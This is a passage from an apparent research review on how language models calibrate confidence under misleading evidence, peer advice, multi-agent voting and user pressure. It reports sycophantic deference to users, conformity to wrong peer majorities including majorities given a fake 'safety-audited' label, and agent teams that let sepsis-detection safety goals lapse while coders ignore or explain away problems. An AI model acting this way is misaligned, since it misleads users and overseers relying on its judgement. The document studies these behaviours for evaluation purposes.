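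| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with one from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage conflicts with the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Reasoning made little difference. Having the models compare the evidence with their memory caught many more misleading passages, but it also stopped them from answering many questions for which the evidence was good. Across all five approaches, 59.6% of the answers given under misleading evidence repeated the planted claim, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were right. Without documents, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so their memory offered little protection. This is further evidence against relying on memory to judge the documents.

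Setiawan counts every answer under misleading evidence as a failure, which is harsh because the prompt told the models to use only the context, and nothing in the context contradicted the planted claim. A careful human reader would often have been fooled too, but could know how often such documents are wrong. If 15% of the shop's warranty pages are out of date and give the wrong terms, an agent that repeats them is right 85% of the time and should be 85% confident, however clear the page is. The model can't work out this figure from a single page, so the shop has to measure it.

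Larger models may be just as easy to mislead. Setiawan reports that Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that the frontier models of that time readily followed coherent false evidence, even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Current frontier models may be better at checking a claim against other sources, but neither Setiawan's experiment nor the *NOVA* study tested any.

### Answer options that include or omit the right answer

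A list of possible answers is also extra information, and it can improve both accuracy and calibration. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested six models on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, first as open questions and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones as options. With the options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, but its ECE was still 0.367.

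Guessing explains part of the gain. If GPT-4o had answered the 35% of questions it could already answer correctly and picked at random on the rest, it would have scored about 51%. The remaining 22 points probably come from recognising answers it couldn't produce unaided and ruling out weak options.

The improvement in calibration is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's self-knowledge than it seems. Overall overconfidence can't exceed ECE, so the model's average confidence with options must have been between about 70% and 77%. Without them it was probably around 80%. Confidence therefore changed little, while accuracy rose to about the same level. The options would also be less useful in practice, where nobody can guarantee that a list contains the right answer.

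Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Four of the five models give consistent results:

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, original options | Mean confidence, right option removed | Wrong with high confidence, right option removed |
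|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

The figures for the fifth model, Llama-3-8B, can't all be right, because they include more confident wrong answers (82.8%) than wrong answers (79.8%).

GPT-5 chose the new option less often than GPT-4o, but it was the safest of the models for an agent with a confidence threshold. Its confidence fell by 12 points, and it made less than half as many high-confidence errors. It would rank last in this table if the ranking counted only how often models abstain.

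The test removes only the right answer and leaves the patient's details unchanged, so it doesn't quite measure what its title suggests. A doctor who knew the answer would want to say "none of these", and "insufficient information" would be an odd substitute. Some models may have picked the closest remaining option for that reason. Still, being sure of a wrong option is a mistake however the alternative is worded.

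### Irrelevant text can shorten reasoning

Irrelevant text can also change how a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) gave five models olympiad-level mathematics problems, either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. The five included larger models than those in the *NOVA* study, among them gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash.

All five models reasoned less after the Shakespeare text, by between 14% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 51% (gpt-oss-120b), and their accuracy fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini's accuracy stayed at 89.6%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini's better results suggest that some stronger models cope well with the added text, but one model is not enough to establish a trend.

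The models didn't seem confused by the extra text. When they mentioned it at all, they briefly dismissed it as irrelevant. On easier mathematics, Qwen3-32B mostly cut back on checking its answer. Its reasoning became 12% shorter up to the first candidate answer and 36% shorter after it.

Rodionov and colleagues then tested confidence separately from the reasoning. They took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written when given only the problem, removed the last 64 tokens and asked the model to rate its confidence. It gave the highest possible score in 62.0% of cases when it saw only the problem and the reasoning, and in 90.4% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before them. The reasoning was identical, so the extra text alone must have raised the confidence.

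The higher confidence scores may be closer to actual accuracy here, because these problems are easy enough that even a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solves 95% of them. On harder problems, the same rise in confidence could push wrong answers over a confidence threshold.

Asking gpt-oss-120b for maximum effort made it reason somewhat longer with and without the extra text, but the text still halved the length of its reasoning. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end of the reasoning recovered some accuracy, and it worked better when the researchers also removed the Shakespeare text. For the refund agent, the practical remedy is to make the final decision in a fresh session that contains only the request and the relevant documents.

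### News and forecasts

Forecasting is a good test of retrieval because no document should contain the answer yet, though this is hard to guarantee. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) compared GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and other models with and without ten news snippets per question. The search accepted only articles from before the question's creation date, but some later ones got through. Such leaks can make retrieval look better than it is. The climate reports may have had the same effect when a search could find the answer printed next to the test sentence.

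*The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tests two small models, Qwen and Hermes, on 500 questions about whether an event would happen. About 15% of the events happened. AUROC here is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Forecaster | Mean forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, news | 49% | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.722 |
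| Qwen, news and a prompt aimed at calibration | 39% | 0.184 | 0.242 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, news | 48% | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.750 |

News improved discrimination in both models but worsened their calibration and Brier scores, because it increased their general tendency to overestimate how likely events were. This is probably because newspapers write about things that might happen and seldom report when they don't. All five versions had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 15%, which would have scored 0.127. Prediction-market prices did much better, at 0.074.

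In every row, ECE is almost equal to the difference between the mean forecast and 15%, so nearly all of it comes from forecasts that are too high. This kind of error is relatively easy to correct, because Platt scaling can lower the forecasts while keeping the improvement in ranking from the news. The adjustment has to be fitted for each model and kind of question, and a stronger model than these two may need a much smaller adjustment.

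## How models weigh their own earlier answer and the answers of other models

An agent's prompt often contains answers as well as documents. The refund agent may reread a decision it made earlier in the conversation, and a second model may check that decision and disagree. The agent should weigh the other model's answer by its reliability, as it would a retrieved document. Its own earlier answer should not affect its judgement, unless that answer rests on work that is no longer in its prompt.

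### How far advice should move a judgement

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The agent has confidence p in one of them, and an adviser who is right with probability r names the other. If the agent's answer is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has probability 1 − r. If the agent's answer is wrong, the adviser is right, which has probability r. Bayes' rule combines these into

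new confidence = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If an agent has a confidence of 0.80 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the agent's confidence should fall to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. This is a drop of 17 points, and the agent should keep its answer. If its confidence fell 2.58 times as far, to about 0.37, the agent would switch. If the adviser agrees, the agent's confidence should rise to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90.

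For questions with two answers, the formula gives a new confidence above 50% whenever p is greater than r, so the agent should keep its answer if its confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss and should not change the agent's confidence.

This reasoning assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated. An agent that reports 80% confidence but is right 65% of the time should defer to an adviser that is right 70% of the time, even though its reported confidence is higher. The reasoning also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, which is rarely true of two language models.

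### Attached to an answer, yet easily talked out of it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with this benchmark. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak is at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. In a second prompt, they told the model that another language model had also answered. They showed this adviser giving the same answer or the opposite one, or masked its answer, and stated its accuracy as between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answers and accuracy.

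The second prompt either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond its prompt, so the researchers could isolate the effect of seeing the answer. They couldn't do this with people, who can't be made to forget an answer. They measured confidence using token probabilities, corrected with temperature scaling, and tracked confidence in the first answer even if Gemma later switched.

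Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Against opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. With its own answer in view and no advice, Gemma never changed it. The next table shows how far its final confidence was above or below the Bayesian value, in percentage points:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
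| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agreeing | +5 | +9 |
| Opposing | −30 | +9 |

Gemma's stubbornness comes from seeing its own answer, which made it 21 points too confident although the prompt contained no new information (top row). Its excessive doubt appears when the answer is hidden (bottom left cell). Opposing advice then lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while agreeing advice raised it only 1.1 times as much. In the bottom right cell, the two errors partly cancel, so the small total doesn't mean Gemma weighed the advice well. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had.

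The same model can therefore seem inclined to keep its answer or to abandon it, depending on the prompt. If the model can see its earlier decision and nobody objects, it becomes more confident in that decision for no reason. If a checker objects, the model's confidence may drop much too far, and the outcome depends on which of the two errors is larger.

The figure of 2.58 is an average of ratios for individual questions, so questions where the correct change is tiny can inflate it. Another result from the study avoids this problem. With the first answer hidden, the researchers found the confidence at which Gemma was as likely to keep its answer as to give it up. It was 77%, 92% and 96% against advisers described as 50%, 60% and 70% accurate. By the simple rule above, it should have equalled the adviser's stated accuracy. Gemma therefore gave up most answers it held with less than 77% confidence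 when an adviser described as only 50% accurate disagreed.

Two other models for which the researchers had token probabilities overreacted to opposing advice by similar factors, 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o changed its answer after opposing advice in 83.8% of cases even when that answer was visible, and its confidence ended 25 points too low. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also changed its answer less often when it was visible (18.1% against 42.6%), but without token probabilities the researchers couldn't compare its confidence with Bayes' rule.

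Kumaran and colleagues tested three simpler explanations for why a model sticks to its earlier answer when it can see that answer. One was that the model just copies the answer without rereading the question. They gave Gemma pairs of two-digit numbers and asked which was even, a task it always got right, and then sometimes showed it the wrong number as its own earlier answer. Gemma replaced the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its real answer in only 8.8%, so it was still processing the question. Another was that text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. To test this, they invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so both the facts and the earlier answer were there. The tendency to stick to the earlier answer was about as strong as before.

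The last control changed only the stated source of the answer. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, Gemma changed it in 33.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it, so that tendency seems to depend on the model treating the answer as its own.

The experiment used older models and an adviser that gave answers without reasons. An agent that is given reasons can check them, and a strong reasoning model may do this well. But the benchmark doesn't depend on the model, so the refund shop can run the same test by telling its agent that a checker of known accuracy disagrees and comparing the agent's change in confidence with the change the formula gives.

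### The same answer in somebody else's name

Models also favour an answer presented as their own when they only have to rate it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how confident they were in a given answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU. They placed the answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. On average, the models rated the same answer higher when it appeared in their own turn, by 16 points when the researchers used the probability of "true", by 18 when they asked for a percentage and by 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". The effect varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 for Qwen3 30B.

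As a simple remedy, they suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they measured confidence. But they asked for confidence in all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong by design, and almost anything that lowers confidence would improve ECE here. An agent needs a confidence estimate only for the answer it has chosen, which is right much more often. The gain for chosen answers may be smaller, and a model that was already calibrated could become underconfident.

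The remedy might also work less well if the model's reasoning comes with the answer, since Mei and colleagues found that moving finished reasoning into a new session didn't by itself lower ECE. An agent reviewing its own patch is in a similar position if the patch comes with the reasoning that produced it.

In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) measured three models' confidence over five turns in which a user made only neutral requests, such as asking for more detail. Between the first and last turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by 3.2 points, GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.1. Only Claude's change was statistically significant. Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise, which seemed plausible because each reply repeats and elaborates earlier ones and so might strengthen a model's attachment to them.

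This is weak evidence either way, because each model answered only 15 questions in this condition. On factual and technical questions, confidence started at 98% or more and had almost no room to rise. The study also reports large changes in ECE, but these are hard to trust. Gemini's ECE supposedly fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it answered the same questions repeatedly in separate sessions, but it can't have learned to judge its answers better because nothing carries over between sessions. There is good evidence that a model's confidence rises when it sees its own answer, but little evidence that it keeps rising as the conversation continues.

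### What several peers are worth

Several advisers can be much stronger evidence than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose an agent is 80% confident in an answer and seven advisers, each right 70% of the time, all choose the other option. If their mistakes are independent, the agent should divide its odds by 0.7/0.3 for each adviser, which lowers its confidence to about 1%. If all seven always make the same mistakes, they count as one adviser, and the agent's confidence should fall only to 63%.

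For votes that are each right with the same probability, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* gives a formula from which one can calculate how many independent votes a group is worth. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the variance of the share of right votes is p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between them. Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives

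effective number of voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation between voters limits the value of a large group. In an example from *Odds Law* (2026), a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters.

Errors from copies of one language model are much more correlated than that. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million estimates from 15 open models, mostly small ones, on questions that call for a rough calculation. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale because the answers ranged over many powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes 30 agents equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, and 30 agents were equivalent to about 1.7 independent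 ones.

Averaging a model's answers reduces only the part of the error that comes from chance, not the part that all the answers share. If the true number is 1,000 and the answers centre on 10,000, they share an error of one power of ten, and chance moves each answer a little above or below 10,000. In this study the chance part was small, so the average of 30 answers had an error only 1.7% smaller than that of a single answer. If the models' answers had centred on the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

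Three rounds of debate among the agents reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, and agents that revised their answers alone improved just as much. After a debate, agreement is a poor measure of confidence because it is almost complete whether or not the answer is right. The refund shop should therefore count votes before its agents see each other's answers.

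Using different models has limited benefit. In the same study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model on its own. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it wasn't possible to tell which one from the vote.

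A vote can still be useful if the shop bases its voting rule on data. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. Shared errors changed how many votes a committee should require when wrongly accepting something does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. The shop should therefore record how often its checkers approve the same bad refund, and use that rate to set the number of approvals it requires.

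### Following peers who are wrong

Models also defer to their peers, which makes the peers' answers even less independent. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people judge the length of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and the people followed the actors about 32% of the time. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted this experiment to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using a text version of the line task along with science questions and logic problems. Each model first answered alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new session, after seven scripted peers had all given the same wrong letter without a reason.

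The researchers also told models in some trials that they and their peers belonged to groups. These could be AI systems and humans, different model families, or a "Group Blue" and a "Group Green" with no meaning at all. In other trials, one of the seven peers dissented and gave the right answer. The table shows how often models adopted the majority's wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of group where labels were used:

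| Peers | Answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| No labels, one dissenter | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| Majority from the model's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Same, with a dissenter from the other group | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Majority from the other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Same, with a dissenter from the model's own group | 5.2% | 3.9% |

A conformity rate of 13.3% isn't obviously a fault. Agreement among seven independent peers would be strong evidence, and a model that kept its answer nearly 87% of the time gave it less weight than such evidence would deserve. Every concession counted as a failure because the majority was always wrong. The test also included questions that a model first got right by a lucky guess, where it had little reason to keep its answer. Within each model, conformity was highest on the tasks that were hardest for other models, as expected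 if models give others' answers more weight when they are unsure.

The effect of the labels is much harder to defend, because being in Group Blue or Group Green has no bearing on who is right. Even so, conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2% when the majority came from the other colour group. A peer's right answer is evidence against the majority, but when that peer came from the other group, models followed their own group's wrong answer more often. The same happened with human dissenters. When one peer labelled as human gave the right answer and six labelled as AI gave a wrong one, the models sided with the AI majority in 20.0% of cases.

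On average, an unlabelled dissenter did not change how often models conformed, whereas in Asch's experiments a single dissenter cut conformity to about 5.5%. But all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with a dissenter, while five of the smaller ones conformed more. Without reasoning, the smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only when the dissenters nearly outnumbered the rest.

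Reasoning halved conformity and removed most of the effect of group labels. But Soffer and colleagues cite research by Qu and colleagues in which step-by-step reasoning also made models less willing to accept a majority that was right. An experiment with only wrong majorities can't detect that effect, so a shop should test its agent with both right and wrong majorities, and count how often it accepts a correct answer as well as how often it gives in to a wrong one.

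Models respond to claims about how trustworthy their peers are. When the prompt labelled the majority giving the wrong answer as safety-aligned or safety-audited, without stating the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%. When the prompt described these peers as lacking this credential, conformity fell to 6.2%. Giving more weight to a reliable source is sensible, as when Gemma switched more often for more accurate advisers, but this credential was only a sentence in the prompt, which an attacker could also write.

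A result from the month before seems to conflict with this. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) put 20 agents in a group discussion about a rule, such as a return to the office, and assigned 16 of them a private opinion against it. Across eight models, 64% to 94% of these opponents expressed support or stayed neutral in public. The rate didn't follow the strength of the authority behind the rule. At the weakest of five levels, where a few people had casually mentioned the rule, it was 88%, and at the other levels, including an order from the top, it was between 80% and 88%. The differences between levels were statistically significant across all runs together (p = 0.005), but not within six of the eight models.

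The two results can both be true because they measure different things. A chief executive's support for an office rule isn't evidence that the rule is good, so an agent has no factual reason to give it more weight than a colleague's. The agents were also playing a role, and their instructions told them to try to fit in. When YS removed that instruction and the statement that others supported the rule, conformity rates still ranged from 52% to 92%. However, the keyword scoring counted neutral remarks as conformity, so these figures include agents that said nothing critical.

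The study is more useful as a warning about relying on what agents say in front of each other. After the discussion, three of the models privately estimated the share of agents who opposed the rule. Their average estimates ranged from 42% to 66%, but the true figure was 80%. Agents had taken each other's public statements as evidence of what the others thought. The refund shop can avoid this by asking each agent in a separate session that doesn't show the others' replies, as Soffer and colleagues also recommend.

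### Teams that check less

Another problem with dividing work among a team is that each agent may leave the checking to another. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams can do better work than a single agent while paying less attention to ethics. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* to look for the cause.

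One of their tasks was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. In a test set of 100 patients, treating the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the experiment showed which one the agents sacrificed. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

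The teams gave up more safety than the single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the two weaker models. But on a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So testing a single agent doesn't predict how a team of the same model will behave, and neither does testing the team on another task.

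To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams of nine agents did each of these less often than a single agent. Coders kept to their own part of the program and often ignored problems outside it, explained them away or left them to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

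Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety in the sepsis task. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. This supports their explanation, but the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it recorded. Requiring it to quote evidence for each behaviour limits this problem. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

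Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. Teams did best when one coder was responsible for the safety of the finished program and had authority to change any part of it, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. These changes brought teams back to about the level of a single agent for every model on the sepsis task, and for every model except Opus 4.6 on the recommender task, where it remained 8 points behind.

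The written requirements seem to have worked differently from the safety lead, which restored the checking itself. The requirements probably just made each coder more cautious, and they didn't make agents test more or notice more problems.

Srinivasan and colleagues' results affect how to interpret a team's confidence, although they didn't measure confidence. Suppose a shop has one agent read a refund request, another look up the warranty and a third approve the payment. Each may report high confidence in its own part while nobody has checked whether the customer should get the money. The shop should give one agent the whole case and the authority to stop the payment, and compare that agent's confidence with the final outcome.

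## How to tell deference to the user from a justified change of mind

A customer asks the refund agent for money back on a broken kettle and adds, "I'm sure it's still under guarantee." The agent's estimate of the chance that this is true rises from 60% to 90%. Some increase is reasonable, because customers know when they bought things. Suppose that, in the shop's records, 90% of customers with a valid guarantee make this remark, and so do 45% of those whose guarantee has run out. The remark then doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3, so the estimate should rise to 75%, and the other 15 points of the increase are sycophancy.

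Researchers rarely know how reliable their simulated users are, so when they count changed answers, they include both justified and sycophantic changes. If they measure lost accuracy instead, they need questions with known answers, and they treat every move towards a mistaken user as a fault, even when the model had good reason to believe the user.

### The same opinion from a user and from somebody else

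*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers to three versions of a question. The first includes a piece of evidence but no one's opinion. The second adds that a person with a common first name believes an outcome will happen, and the third replaces that name with "I". In separate prompts, the model also estimates how likely the outcome was before the evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen. Bayes' rule combines these estimates into the probability the model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence, if it is consistent with itself.

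Suppose a model gives a sale a 0.5 chance of going through. It would expect the evidence with probability 0.6 if the sale goes through and 0.3 if it doesn't. The consistent answer is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

The model's actual estimate is 0.70 after the evidence alone, 0.74 when Emma believes in the sale and 0.85 when the user does. The first increase, 0.04, is the effect of hearing anyone's opinion, and the further 0.11 is the user effect. Atwell and colleagues measure both in log odds (logits), where equal steps correspond to equal amounts of evidence. On that scale, the effect of anyone's opinion is 0.20 and the user effect is 0.69.

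They tested models on forecasting how conversations such as negotiations end, judging whether actions are moral, and judging whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country. These are the results when a model gave a single percentage:

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Further effect when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
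| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user effect was statistically significant in all six models but varied greatly in size. An effect of 1.16 moves a model from 50% to 76%, while an effect of 0.07 moves it to just under 52%. About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total movement also occurred when a third party held the opinion. Without the third-party comparison, researchers would have counted all of that movement as sycophancy.

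The third party is an imperfect control, though. A user may know more about their own negotiation than Emma does, in which case the user's opinion deserves more weight. On the other hand, Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one person's opinion can imply that the user shares it, so some of the third-party effect may be sycophancy too.

Atwell and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the model's own Bayesian value. In the example, the user's opinion increases the error from 0.03 to 0.18. But a model that reacts too little to evidence might say 0.55 after the evidence alone and 0.66 once the user agrees, which reduces its error from 0.12 to 0.01. In all six models, when the model had updated too little and then moved towards the user, its error fell by between 0.09 and 0.36. They call this being right for the wrong reason, since the same shift towards the user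 would do harm on the next question. When a model had already updated too much, its error rose by 0.03 to 0.21, as it must when an answer that is already too high rises further.

These error figures include more than unjustified deference. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' answers had a typical error of 0.20 to 0.45 against their own Bayesian values, so their stated probabilities were already inconsistent. The Bayesian value also leaves out the opinion, so any weight a model gives the opinion counts towards the error, even if that weight is justified.

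Training against the error made Llama 3.2 1B less partial to the user but much easier for others to sway. Fine-tuning the model on its most consistent answers reduced the user effect from 1.16 to 0.12 and raised the effect of a third party's opinion from about zero to 0.66.

### Credible sources move models more than users do

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that models defer to users as part of a general tendency to revise answers when new information is added to the prompt. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept the ones it answered correctly. To each of these they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had judged most plausible, and they varied who endorsed it.

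The models changed their answers far more often in response to a professor, a textbook or several independent sources than to a user who wrote "I believe the answer is ...". The user did have more influence than a friend or stranger with no credentials, which agrees with the user effect in *BASIL*. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave its past accuracy as 90% than as 50% or 20%. Some of those changes were justified even though the new answer was wrong, because under the Bayesian rule for advice, a model that is 85% confident should normally defer to a source that is right 90% of the time.

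In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong options in the same prompt. When the models changed their answer, they sided more often with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, in many cases by a large margin. Models that were mainly deferring to the user should have sided more often with the user.

The models readily followed an answer returned by a lookup tool, and most followed it almost as often when the user only said that the tool had returned it. A customer who writes "your system shows a three-year guarantee" could therefore influence the refund agent nearly as much as the system itself. The shop should have the agent run the lookup rather than accept the customer's account.

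Shapira and colleagues then tested whether models that resist users also resist good information. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the added sentence gave the right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic, but Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from a credible source, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

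Neither pattern is good. If the figures average over equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, Opus accepted at most 54% of the credible sources' correct suggestions, and Sonnet accepted at least 96% of their wrong ones. A test that only counts how often a model gives in to users would rank Opus far ahead of Sonnet and miss the corrections Opus refused.

### Reducing sycophancy can reduce useful updating

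The same trade-off appeared when Shapira and colleagues tried to make models less sycophantic. In one system prompt, they asked the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. In another, they told it to treat claims as hypotheses and not to change its answer merely because the user pushed back. On two open models, they also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Methods that reduced deference to the user also reduced deference to credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones. The prompts mentioned only users, so the models generalised the instruction to other sources.

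To test whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, the researchers disabled weights that seemed to contribute to sycophancy. They collected 512 examples in which Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B had given up a right answer because a user doubted it or suggested another. For every weight w (one of the billions of numbers that training adjusts), they estimated how much less likely those sycophantic answers would become if w were zero. The estimate is −w × ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ is the loss, a number that rises as an answer becomes less probable. They excluded weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates to zero.

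This is about one weight in ten million, yet it changed behaviour a good deal. When users pushed back after an answer, Llama had given in 84.7% of the time and now did so 48.6% of the time. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had no effect. Scores on most general tests stayed close to their original level. But the models also responded less to reliable sources that corrected a mistake. The table shows how far a claim moved the model towards the answer it named, in log odds:

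| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

Llama's response to good corrections fell by more than half, while its response to users' mistakes fell by only about a third. Qwen did better, as its response to good corrections fell by a quarter and its response to users' mistakes fell by two fifths.

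Repeating the selection using only examples with reliable sources picked out 30% of the same weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama, compared with 1% or less for weights selected on plain factual recall. This overlap is far too large for chance, but smaller than the 70% to 85% found when the original selection was repeated with new sycophancy examples. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same weights and partly on different ones.

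The experiment doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. The examples that defined which behaviour to protect included no useful corrections, so the procedure had no safeguard against removing weights that support such corrections. A method that explicitly protects these corrections might do better.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a prompting method that shows some promise for reducing deference to the user. They asked models debate questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark leaning towards yes or no. The method has the model note what the user suggested, consider the opposite suggestion, and say what it would answer if it ignored the user, all before giving its answer. With this method, Llama 4 Scout was about 1.2 times as likely to answer "yes" after a remark of medium certainty leaning towards yes as after one leaning towards no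 (a score of 0.07, which is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio). Telling the model not to be sycophantic, without these steps, had made it more sycophantic.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to factual evidence under this method, as it should. But the test covered only one model and used evidence for or against a claim, whereas Shapira and colleagues used bare statements from reliable sources. The method also overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with users and became more likely to do so.

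### Whether the model is seeking approval

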